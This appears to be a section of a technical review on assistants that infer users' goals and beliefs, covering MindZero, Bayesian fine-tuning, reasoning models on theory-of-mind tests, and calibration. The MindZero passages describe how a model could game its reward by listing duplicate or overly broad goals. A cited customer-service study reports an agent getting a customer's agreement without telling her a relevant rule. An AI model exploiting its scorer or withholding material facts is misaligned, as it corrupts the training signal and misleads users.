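Training on the Bayesian Assistant's answers works better than training on correct answers, even though the Assistant is often wrong, probably because the correct answers depend on facts the model can't see. Suppose that after one round, 60% of the users who fit the evidence would choose flight 1 and 40% would choose flight 2. The set of correct answers then contains both flights for what looks like the same question. The Bayesian Assistant gives one answer based on the evidence, so the model can learn a consistent rule.

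The last two columns, for hotels and shopping, matter more for assistants because the models had trained only on flights. Choosing hotels is a similar problem with different features, but the shopping task uses real products with written descriptions, and shoppers may want anything from a particular size to a washable fabric. Nobody has written an exact Bayesian program for the shopping task because there are too many possible preferences and they are too hard to define. Training on flights still improved the models' shopping recommendations, although training directly on shopping conversations worked better.

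This kind of transfer has limits. When Li and colleagues trained models on two of their three puzzle tasks and tested them on the third, the trained models did no better than the untrained one. The three tasks (films, logic circuits and guessing a hidden word) have much less in common than flights and hotels do.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the flight models on choices made by 500 people. Every method did worse than with simulated users, because people's choices often conflicted with the preferences they had stated. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant outperformed it on these choices, which is evidence that a network can be less brittle than the exact program it learned from. But the untrained models also did well from the start, presumably because most people want cheaper flights, and the trained models did better than them in only some of the three model families.

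A network trained to imitate a Bayesian program might have learned a set of shortcuts rather than anything like Bayesian inference. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the flight models to find out. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched its choices 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When the Bayesian-trained model differed from the Assistant, it tended to pick the Assistant's second choice, while the other model's errors were more evenly spread.

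The researchers could also estimate the user's preferences from the models' internal activity with simple linear formulas. To test whether the models used this information, they overwrote part of the activity with a pattern typical of a user who, for example, strongly prefers low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when Bayes' rule implied it should and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%, little better than chance. So the first model seems to use something like a belief about the user, though not consistently. Both models were also overconfident, putting more probability on their chosen flight than the Bayesian Assistant did. A later section discusses this problem.

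Some of the inference may not fit into one pass. In the film task, Li and colleagues first trained a model to output only its questions and its final recommendation, and it found the user's best film 7.9% of the time. A near-exact calculation from the same questions and answers would have found it 44.8% of the time, so the model was asking useful questions but failing to work out what the answers implied. Success rose to 40.9% when the researchers trained the model to write down its estimate of the user's preferences at each turn and a score for every film at the end. The program it had copied found the best film 56.2% of the time. This writing takes time, and the researchers raised the limit on the final answer from 32 tokens to 640.

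### Learning from behaviour alone

Training a network to imitate a Bayesian program works only if someone can write that program for at least one similar task. MindZero, the household helper described at the start, needs only records of what people did and a way to score explanations of their actions.

At each step, the language model receives a description of the scene and the person's actions so far, and returns a short list of possible goals with probabilities that sum to one. In the household version, the list has ten goals, each with a type of task, the objects it needs and the place they should go. During training, a separate program estimates how probable the observed actions would be under each goal and how plausible the goal is to begin with. A planner estimates the action probabilities in the grid game, and a much larger language model, with 235 billion parameters, makes both estimates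 for the household tasks.

The reward for a list combines these scores with the model's own probabilities, q:

R = Σ qᵢ × ln(likelihoodᵢ × priorᵢ) − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

The score has two parts. The first is a sum that is high when the model puts its probability on goals that explain the actions well, and the second is the entropy, which rises as the model spreads its probability out. For each situation, the training program samples 32 lists, scores them, and adjusts the model towards those that score above the group's average. After training, the assistant no longer needs the scorer.

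Zhang and colleagues trained the household model on just 20 recorded episodes, containing 968 steps. Going through them 20 times with 32 lists of ten goals per step produces about 6.2 million goals to score. They used eight high-end graphics cards, four of them to run the large scoring model. We can't calculate a break-even count without knowing how many hours the cards ran.

### What the reward teaches

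The reward formula determines which probabilities the model should learn to give. Let wᵢ be the likelihood times the prior for goal i, and let W be the sum of these products over the list. The exact posterior, restricted to the goals on the list, is pᵢ = wᵢ / W. Replacing wᵢ with W × pᵢ in the reward gives:

R = ln W − Σ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum is the KL divergence from q to p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are identical. So for any list, the reward is highest when the model gives each goal its exact posterior probability within that list. The only other way to increase the reward is to raise W by listing goals with larger products.

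In the folder example, the products were 0.10 for reinstalling (A), 0.18 for freeing space (B) and 0.12 for abandoning the project (C). If the model can list only two goals, the best choice is B and C, with a W of 0.30. The best probabilities for them are 0.60 and 0.40, which give a reward of ln 0.30, or −1.20. If the model assigns 0.90 and 0.10 instead, the reward falls to −1.43. Listing A and B gives a reward of at most −1.27.

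If a goal is missing from the list, the reward favours probabilities that are correct only if the person has one of the listed goals. With all three goals on the list, goal B has a probability of 0.45, and dropping goal A raises it to 0.60. The formula also treats the large language model's estimates as correct, so if that model misjudges how people lay a table, MindZero learns the same misjudgment.

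Without the entropy term, the reward would just be the weighted average of the values ln wᵢ. It would be highest when the model put all its probability on the single best goal, however close the runner-up was.

The entropy term might reward a model for listing the same goal twice. Suppose the model lists "free disk space" and "make room on the disk", and the scorer gives each the full product of 0.18. W is now 0.36, and the reward is −1.02. That beats the −1.20 for listing B and C, even though the list contains only one real goal. Each extra copy of a goal adds to the total in the same way.

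The gain would disappear if the prior split B's probability between its two wordings, since each would then have a product of 0.09. MindZero's scorers don't split it. The grid version gives every goal the same prior, and in the household version a language model rates the plausibility of each goal separately.

The output format prevents the most obvious duplicates. A grid goal is a pair of objects with the nearer one first, so the model can't list the same pair in both orders. Household goals have fixed fields, so the model can't reword them, and it is instructed to vary the objects and their numbers. But three plates with three forks and three plates with four forks are still separate goals, even though they call for nearly the same help. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues credit the variety in MindZero's guesses to the prior, the use of several hypotheses and the entropy term.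 They don't report how many of the ten goals would lead to different actions. A designer using this reward could merge repeated goals before scoring them.

### How much faster the help became

The helper's speedup is the time a person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one, so a speedup of 19.1% means about 16% less time. The table shows results for the simulated household tasks, with computation in trillions of arithmetic operations. The researchers could not estimate computation for the two commercial models.

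| Model that infers the goal | Speedup | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% | 213 |
| Qwen3-4B with MindZero | 19.1% | 201 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 1.7% | 656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with MindZero | 17.4% | 608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 2.3% | 244 |
| Llama-3.2-3B with MindZero | 4.3% | 235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 1,102 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | – |

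Training made the 4-billion-parameter model more helpful than one from the same family that needed over five times as much computation. It worked poorly for the smallest model, which couldn't produce lists in the required format. Zhang and colleagues first had to train that model on examples from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, and they think it learned the low quality of Llama's guesses along with the format.

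In the grid game, where the helper must infer which two of eight objects a person wants to put together, MindZero gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two model sizes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. An assistant that acts on its inferences needs them to be stable as well as accurate on average.

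With the full method, the 4-billion-parameter household model achieved a speedup of 19.1%. Removing the prior reduced this to 17.0%. The prior is meant to stop the model from exploiting the scorer, since a goal that includes every object in the kitchen makes almost any action look probable. Training with a single hypothesis gave the 10.3% speedup mentioned earlier. Removing the entropy term reduced the speedup most, to 5.2%, which fits the prediction that the model would then commit to one goal. It is less clear why this version did worse than the one that listed only one goal, but with 16 test episodes, some of the difference may be chance.

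Question answering gives the only direct comparison with the sampling methods from the previous section. On questions about people searching for objects at home, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 42.8% correctly before training and 72.7% after. AutoToM, running on the same model, scored 54.7% and used about 14 times as much computation as MindZero. When AutoToM ran on Gemini-3-Flash, it scored 80.2%, higher than any version of MindZero. The trained network's advantage is therefore largest when the assistant has to run on a small model. MindZero had trained on episodes from the same benchmark, rewritten in the test's two-choice format, while AutoToM had no training for it.

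### The study with people

Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University used a computer to carry out four household tasks in a simulated apartment. They worked alone or with the helper, which used the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, the same model trained with MindZero, or Gemini-3-Flash. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash.

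MindZero did better than the untrained model on all four tasks. On two of them, people were slower with the untrained model's help than they were alone, with a speedup as low as -18.5%. MindZero's speedup ranged from 7.6% on one task to 37.5% on another.

Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash (p = 0.24) and describe the two as comparable, but the study was too small to establish that. The standard errors they report, 6.3 and 6.4 percentage points, match those calculated from the four task averages, so the comparison seems to rest on four numbers for each helper. It could easily have missed a real difference of several points in either direction. The improvement over the untrained model is more convincing because it is larger and appears in every task.

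### How far the MindZero results reach

The live tests leave out AutoToM and ThoughtTracing, the methods that MindZero is meant to replace. Zhang and colleagues judged these methods too slow for real-time help and tested them only on questions. The methods may be too slow, but the researchers could have paused the simulation while each one finished. That would have shown how good each method's help was apart from the delay, and so how much quality an assistant loses by using the faster method.

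The compute figures don't show how long a user would wait, either. They are calculated as twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, which counts every token equally. A language model can read many input tokens at once but has to write its output one token at a time, so two systems with the same total can have very different delays. The input also grows during a session, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation, so even a one-pass method can exceed its latency budget late in a long task.

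In the grid game, only MindZero's instructions included the hint that the simulated person always picks up the nearer object first, which was how the researchers had programmed it. That hint may account for some of the gap between a speedup of 23% and none. The household comparison looks fairer, although one of the two test apartments also appears on the list of training apartments. The large models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, and newer versions have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

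The household system is only partly a one-pass method. The network produces its list of goals in one pass, and a sampling program then keeps those goals as particles and carries them from one step to the next, as AutoToM does. The system of Jha and colleagues also uses a trained network to supply good guesses to a slower method that keeps track of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the household system without the particles, so it isn't known how much of the 19.1% speedup the network would achieve alone.

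## Whether more computation per turn gives better inferences

In the MindZero comparison, the large commercial models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Some researchers expect that a general-purpose reasoning model, which is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, would infer goals and beliefs well enough to make special training unnecessary. Others find that longer reasoning mostly makes the user wait. Developers can adjust how much reasoning many models write, so it is fairly easy to test whether more of it improves the inferences.

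Optimists can point to mathematics and programming, where training models to reason in more steps brought large gains. Doubters reply that a program can check code or calculations but not guesses about people's thoughts, so extra steps are as likely to replace a good first guess with a worse one as to improve a bad one.

### Reasoning models and their plain counterparts

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM questions are about where characters think an object is, with beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep. ToMATO questions are about what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, and ToMBench questions cover a broad range of mental states. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the plain model, then for the reasoning model.

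| Plain → reasoning | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

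The reasoning model did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO. Only the two Qwen rows compare the same model with and without reasoning.

The amount of reasoning mattered most on HiToM, where OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Effort made little difference on the other two sets. When Gong and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, compared with 48.1% without the cut-off. They also tried stopping a model when it was about to write "wait" for the third time, since reasoning models tend to write that word before going back over their work. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM, but it barely helped Qwen3-32B, and it made some models slightly worse on ToMBench.

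The experiment's settings may have produced part of this pattern. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for models that supported a limit. At four or five characters per token, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same range where DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM are concentrated. A model that reached the limit before answering would be marked wrong. Forcing it to answer at 1,500 tokens would prevent that failure, even if the extra reasoning had done no harm. An assistant with a latency budget can also run out of room before it answers.

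Removing the answer options also helped the reasoning models. HiToM lists 15 possible locations, and without the list DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues found that the reasoning models, when given a list, often tried to justify each option instead of following the story. Users don't give an assistant a list of their possible goals, so the scores without options are probably more relevant. A system that lists hypotheses before reasoning about them could have the same problem, though.

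### Newer models on harder questions

Those models are all out of date now. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also found that HiToM mostly doesn't measure what its labels suggest.

A fourth-level question in HiToM has the form "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines the answer and the nesting doesn't change it. Only 3 of the 120 fourth-level questions depend on four separate events. In 85% of the 120, the correct answer is also the answer to a simpler question or the object's real location, so a model can do well without following the nested beliefs. Each question also appears in two prompt formats, and for 55 of the 120 the answer key gives the two copies different answers. A model that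 answers both copies the same way therefore can't score above 77% at this level.

The replacement benchmark, HopToM, ties each level of belief to a different event. When the four newer models answered immediately, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at the first level to 20.0% at the fourth and 21.9% at the fifth. With extended reasoning, they reached 60.5% at the fourth level and 57.9% at the fifth. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, since the first averages over stories and scripted dialogues while the paper compares methods mainly on the stories. But that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points, so longer reasoning does help current models on this sort of question.

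However, these questions are closer to logic puzzles than to most of what an assistant has to infer. Each step, starting with who saw the cake move, has a definite answer, but an assistant may not be able to work out from the conversation why a programmer wants a folder deleted.

Even on the puzzles, organising the computation helped more than extending it. In a method called HopTrace, the language model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary program then looks up the answer to each question. With extended reasoning switched on for the first step, HopTrace raised accuracy to 83.2% at the fourth level and 85.8% at the fifth. Without it, HopTrace used an average of 4,235 tokens per story to answer nine questions. Two earlier methods, which call the model more than 30 times per story, used 86,259 and 164,641 tokens to answer five questions.

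*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reports a similar pattern on five theory-of-mind benchmarks. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when it reasoned and answered without further instructions, 77.7% when asked to organise its reasoning as a ledger of observations, beliefs and goals, and 95.6% when a program kept the ledger and applied rules such as "only observed changes update a belief". I don't expect gains that large in real conversations, because Qian and colleagues adapted the system to each benchmark, and benchmark stories follow stricter rules about who sees what than real conversations do.

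### What longer reasoning changes

A more modest claim is that reasoning makes a model's answers steadier. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave several models standard psychological tests and then 14 questions that alter the familiar puzzles. In one, Jake puts toys into a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but changed its answer when asked why.

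On the 14 twisted questions, Claude scored 0.71 out of 1 with reasoning and 0.50 without. With reasoning, it got full marks on ten questions and zero on the other four, which nearly every other model also failed. In one of the four, someone moves a flower while its owner is out. The flower was on top of a chest, not inside it, so the owner can see on returning that it has gone. In its reasoning, Claude labelled the story a classic false-belief task and wrongly gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model reach answers it was already capable of, more than it adds new ability. They also say that they can't tell from their data how large the effect is.

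An assistant would benefit from steadier answers, since users phrase the same request in many ways. But more reasoning can also push a model towards one kind of conclusion. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from the ThoughtTracing study by Kim and colleagues, including these for OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Reasoning effort | Person holds a false belief | Person holds a true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
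| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The average obscures a large change in o3-mini's answers. At high effort, the model treated nearly everyone as mistaken. An assistant built on it would rarely miss a programmer's false belief about a folder, but it would often wrongly correct programmers who knew what was in it. By contrast, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more effort.

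Reasoning can also change what a model takes a sentence to mean. If a user says some of the tests failed, most listeners assume that some passed. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models draw this kind of inference from "some" and "or" as the amount of reasoning varied. With more reasoning, 30 of 40 open models became more literal about one or both words. So did GPT-5, by about 20 percentage points. Two DeepSeek-V4 models became less literal about "some".

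Kou and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer. Qwen3-8B read "some" as "not all", the ordinary reading, in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. Yet full reasoning helped the same model understand indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to a question about fingerprints, and raised its accuracy on one set of them by 17.5 points. The best token limit therefore depends on the kind of remark the user has made.

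### Drawing more from a small model

A developer can also use more computation by sampling many answers from a model instead of training it to reason at length. Hu and Zhu (2026) did this in *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models*, using three models with under 4 billion parameters each and no further training. Two of the three had already been tuned to follow instructions.

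A language model normally picks one token at a time, so it can commit to a likely opening that leads only to unlikely answers. Suppose it starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. The most probable complete answer begins with B and has probability 0.40, compared with 0.06 for each answer that begins with A. If each choice is sharpened separately, by raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling, the model opens with A 84% of the time. Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers in the same way makes it open with B more than 99% of the time.

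Computing the probability of every complete answer would take far too long, so Hu and Zhu's method picks a random point in the current answer, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the result according to how probable the whole text is. It accepts most changes at first and gradually becomes stricter. On 400 questions about what a person believes, given what they did, the method outperformed both step-by-step prompting and sampling with a fixed degree of strictness.

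The result suggests that small models contain more information about minds than their quick answers show, but extracting it takes a lot of computation, with up to 160 partial rewrites for one answer. The method also searches for a single best answer, so the samples along the way are not draws from a posterior, and an assistant couldn't count them to estimate how sure it should be.

### Better inferences and better help

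More reasoning improves some inferences about users, but it may not make an assistant more helpful. In *UXBench* (2026), higher reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy at spotting dissatisfied users from 50.3% to 61.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 42.1% to 49.3%. It made little difference to how well the models replied to users or recovered from a failure. Other inferences improved little, if at all. On 21 stories in *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 labelled 92.0% of beliefs correctly at low effort and 92.5% at medium. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reasoning changed accuracy at predicting individual survey answers by no more than 2 points and took substantially more time.

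In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for the gap. They tested five models as customer-service agents, with and without a required private reasoning step before every action. The step lowered the success rate in 10 of 15 comparisons. GPT-5 fell from 74.8% to 69.6% on shop requests and from 50.7% to 42.0% on airline requests, though GPT-4.1 improved from 44.0% to 52.0% on airline requests.

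In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. The agent without the reasoning step warned her that it could only cancel the whole order, and she decided to keep it. The agent with the step made notes on her request, then asked her to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and she agreed. When the researchers added the missing information to the agent's message in failed conversations, the next action was right more often than when they added only extra words. A prompt that told agents to disclose such information also undid much of the harm. So part of the problem was that the agents reasoned privately and didn't tell the user what they needed to know.

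Computation aimed at the user's reaction looks more promising. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict the user's response and revise its work before receiving it. In conversations that needed any feedback, adding the prediction training cut the number of replies users had to write by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks.

### Computing more only when it pays

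Longer reasoning helps in some cases and hurts in others, so an assistant might do best to decide case by case whether to use it. On HiToM's fourth-level questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 of 240 correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it. Always reasoning gives 45% accuracy and never reasoning gives 40%, but picking the better option for each question would give 61%. Some of those differences are due to chance, which no method of choosing could exploit.

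The usual rule for choosing compares what an assistant expects to gain from a better-informed decision with what the delay costs:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after computing − expected value of the best choice now − cost of delay

Suppose the right help is worth +1 to the user, the wrong help −2 and holding back 0. A slow inference would identify the user's goal with certainty, but the delay would reduce the value of the help by 0.3. If the assistant's fast guess is right with probability p, helping now is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, on average. Running the slow inference first is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever the value of p.

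| Confidence in the fast guess | Helping now | Best choice now | Computing first | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.20 | 0 (hold back) | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 (help) | 0.70 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.85 (help) | 0.70 | −0.15 |

When the assistant is 60% confident about the user's goal, slow inference is well worth the wait. At 90%, the benefit of slow inference only offsets the delay, and at 95% the assistant should help immediately. Under this rule, ambiguous requests trigger slow inference most often, and they can also require the most computation.

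More computation helps only if it could change what the assistant does. Helping has a positive expected value only when confidence is above two thirds, so if a slower inference would only raise confidence from 50% to 60%, the assistant would hold back either way and the user would have waited for nothing. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) timed commercial assistants on an eye-chart task. Switching Grok to its thinking mode raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6%, but the median time rose from 8 seconds to 85. A GPT model also slowed down, from 70 seconds to 104, and became slightly less accurate. How much a delay matters varies a lot. Many people would wait 85 seconds for a difficult piece of code, but in a spoken conversation the delay would probably outweigh any benefit from a correct guess.

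The rule is weak because it uses the confidence of the fast guess to decide whether that guess needs checking. Suppose the assistant reports 95% confidence, but guesses at that level are right only 60% of the time. Under the rule, it should help at once, for an apparent expected value of 0.85. The true expected value is −0.20, and the slow inference it skipped would have been worth 0.70. The rule therefore misses errors made with high confidence. Methods that use a reasoning model's confidence to stop it early, including several surveyed in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), have the same weakness. So does AutoToM's trade of certainty against model size.

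A partial remedy is to run the slow inference on a random sample of confident cases, which will soon reveal whether the 95% is inaccurate. If it is accurate, checking one case in twenty loses an average of 0.0075 per request (0.15 ÷ 20).

### Dividing the work between fast and slow systems

An assistant can answer and reason at the same time if two systems can work at once. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a sleep-coaching assistant split into a Talker and a Reasoner. The Talker replies immediately, while the Reasoner works more slowly, making plans and keeping a written model of the user's goals, problems and habits in a shared memory. The Talker reads this memory before each reply.

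The drawback is that the Talker may rely on outdated information about the user. This does little harm when it is asking about someone's bedtime but matters more when the user wants a plan, so the designers have the Talker wait for the Reasoner at that stage. The shared-control robot arm described earlier divides the work similarly, with quick updates from the joystick and slower proposals from a language model.

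An assistant can also work out what the user now believes while the user reads its last reply, which takes 50 seconds for 200 words at 240 words a minute. HopTrace suits this because its records can be reused for any number of later questions. Building them took between 4 and 217 seconds per story, depending on the model, so the faster models could finish before the user finished reading.

In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues had models process a problem's background before receiving the question. On modified mathematics problems, the models then needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The savings were largest when the question was easy to predict from the background. Preparing for a user's next request should likewise save much more computation when a programmer is halfway through a routine bug fix than when the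 user is about to change the subject.

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. In terms of the example above, the harm from a wrong reply to someone in distress is far greater than 2, so the slow model is worth its delay even when the fast one seems confident. But a quick classifier has to detect the distress first, so a distressed user whose messages look ordinary stays with the fast model.

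The following month, OpenAI retrained its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognise and respond to distress, and began sending it sensitive messages instead. That moved the computation from the conversation into training, as amortized inference does. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, and ChatGPT may handle these conversations differently in late 2026.

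## What each approximation loses in calibration

The rule for when to compute more depends on the assistant's confidence in its first guess, and every way of saving computation can distort that confidence. A sampling method may leave the right goal out of its samples, while a trained network or a language model may assign too high a probability to its answer. Few researchers who build these systems have measured the distortion.

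### Goals that a sample misses

If a goal has probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A goal with a probability of 0.05 is missing from 10 draws about 60% of the time and from 100 draws about 0.6% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to below 5% takes 59 draws, or 299 if the goal's probability is 0.01.

These misses matter most when the user wants something unusual, because many programs sample goals before using the evidence. Suppose a programmer has a goal with a prior probability of 0.05 and does something 19 times as probable under that goal as under any other. The exact posterior is 0.50. A program that draws ten goals from the prior misses this goal in 60% of runs and gives it a probability of zero. In the other runs, the goal makes up at least a tenth of the sample, twice its prior probability, so the program gives it at least 0.68. Each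 user gets the result of only one run, which is never 0.50.

SIPS, the sampling method from the block-stacking tests, avoids this by starting with ten particles for every goal on its list, but that doesn't help a user whose goal isn't listed. If one request in ten has an unlisted goal and looks just like the others, goals the program gives a probability of 0.90 will be right only 81% of the time. Designers can't always fix this by writing a longer list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes the set of things a user might intend as too large to enumerate when they are expressed in language.

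A program can also miss the user's plan, because each SIPS particle holds only one plan. If a fifth of the plans the program might draw for the user's goal follow the user's actual route, there is an 11% chance that none of that goal's ten particles has such a plan. The goal then loses almost all its weight until rejuvenation repairs one of the plans.

### When a few particles carry all the weight

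The open-ended version of SIPS draws words from a letter model, which rarely produces "chump". In an invented example, "chump" has an exact posterior of 0.20 but makes up only 1% of proposals. Twenty draws miss it 82% of the time. When it appears, the program divides by its small proposal probability, so a single copy gets a weight of 0.57 and the user sees the word's probability jump from zero to far too high. As the tower grows, the letter model produces "chump" more often, which is why the program tends to find it late.

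That single copy also shows how weight collapse happens. The 20 particles in this example have an effective sample size of 3.0. Weights can be concentrated because the evidence points to one goal, but the concentration is a mistake when it comes from which particles the program happened to draw.

Resampling restores the effective sample size but not the lost variety of goals. Ten equally weighted copies of one goal have an effective sample size of 10, although they represent only one goal. This loss can happen by chance alone. If ten particles start evenly split between two goals and nothing the user does favours either, random resampling will eliminate one goal after a dozen or so rounds on average, and the program will then assign probability 1 to the other without any evidence for it. Resampling schemes that spread the copies more evenly reduce this drift, and a designer can watch for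 it by tracking the number of distinct goals as well as the effective sample size.

Another remedy is to draw a new set of particles at every step. Jha and colleagues found that this worked better in their block-moving game than carrying particles forward, because their network produced much better goal proposals once it had more of the game as input. However, the program must score each new set against everything that has happened so far.

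Kwisthout and van Rooij analysed a majority vote over random settings of the hidden variables. The winner's share of the votes is easy to mistake for its probability. Suppose all settings are equally probable, and a goal has a probability of 0.51 in 90% of them and 0.10 in the rest. The goal wins 90% of the votes, but its overall probability is 0.47.

### Which mistakes a training objective punishes

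A network's calibration depends partly on which direction of KL divergence its training reduces. For example, suppose a robot is watching a person reach towards five cups in a row. The exact posterior P has two peaks, because the person probably wants either the leftmost or the rightmost cup. The network can output only one peak, which can be narrow or wide. The table compares two distributions Q that it could output.

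| | Cup 1 | Cup 2 | Cup 3 | Cup 4 | Cup 5 | KL from P to Q | KL from Q to P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior P | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Spread-out answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 1.31 |
| Settled answer | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.63 |

The divergence from P to Q weights each error by the exact posterior. The settled answer does badly on this measure because it gives only 0.01 to cup 5, which the person wants almost half the time. The divergence from Q to P weights each error by the network's own probabilities, so giving cup 5 too little probability adds almost nothing to it. The spread-out answer does badly on this second measure because it puts a total of 0.60 on three cups that the person almost certainly doesn't want.

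Neither approximation is calibrated. A network that settles on one goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to a cup that the person wants 48% of the time, which would make a robot too confident. A network that spreads probability across several goals assigns the same cup 0.20, which would make the robot hesitate.

Jha and colleagues train their goal networks on the divergence from P to Q. Neural posterior estimation, a common way for scientists to learn posteriors from simulations, does the same, as Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* MindZero's reward uses the divergence from Q to P. Its format gives each goal on the list a separate probability, so it can represent two peaks, and the exact posterior would score best in either direction. But it may leave goals out, because dropping a goal with a posterior of 0.05 adds only 0.05 to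 the divergence from Q to P. The same omission would make the divergence from P to Q infinite.

The flight-booking models that learned from the Bayesian Assistant were trained on a third kind of objective, copying the Assistant's top choice. If the Assistant gives two flights probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the training example shows only the first. The loss on that example is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that flight, so training doesn't directly teach it how close the decision was.

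Tsvilodub and colleagues found some of the expected loss of calibration, but less than one might fear. The models were overconfident, and they made more errors when the Assistant was less sure. Still, the uncertainty in the Bayesian-trained model's choices correlated with the Assistant's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on correct answers. Presumably, when the decision is close, the flight the Assistant chooses varies from one example to the next, and the model learns some of that variation.

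### The amortization gap

A network can also fall short of the best answer its format allows. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divides the total error into two parts. The approximation gap is the distance from the exact posterior to the best answer the format allows. The amortization gap is the extra error from using one set of learned rules for every case instead of working out the best answer for each.

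In the cup example, the single-peaked answer with the lowest divergence from Q to P gives 0.80 to cup 1 and 0.05 to each of the others. Its divergence of 0.50 is the approximation gap. If the network gives the settled answer from the table, which has a divergence of 0.63, the difference of 0.13 is its amortization gap.

According to *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018), a richer output format reduces the first gap, and adjusting the answer for each case reduces the second. The adjustment happens while the user waits, so it uses up some of the time that amortization saved. Ko and Domke (2026) make this step optional in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*. Their network outputs a bell-shaped posterior for many kinds of model, and reweighting samples from that posterior can make the answer more accurate.

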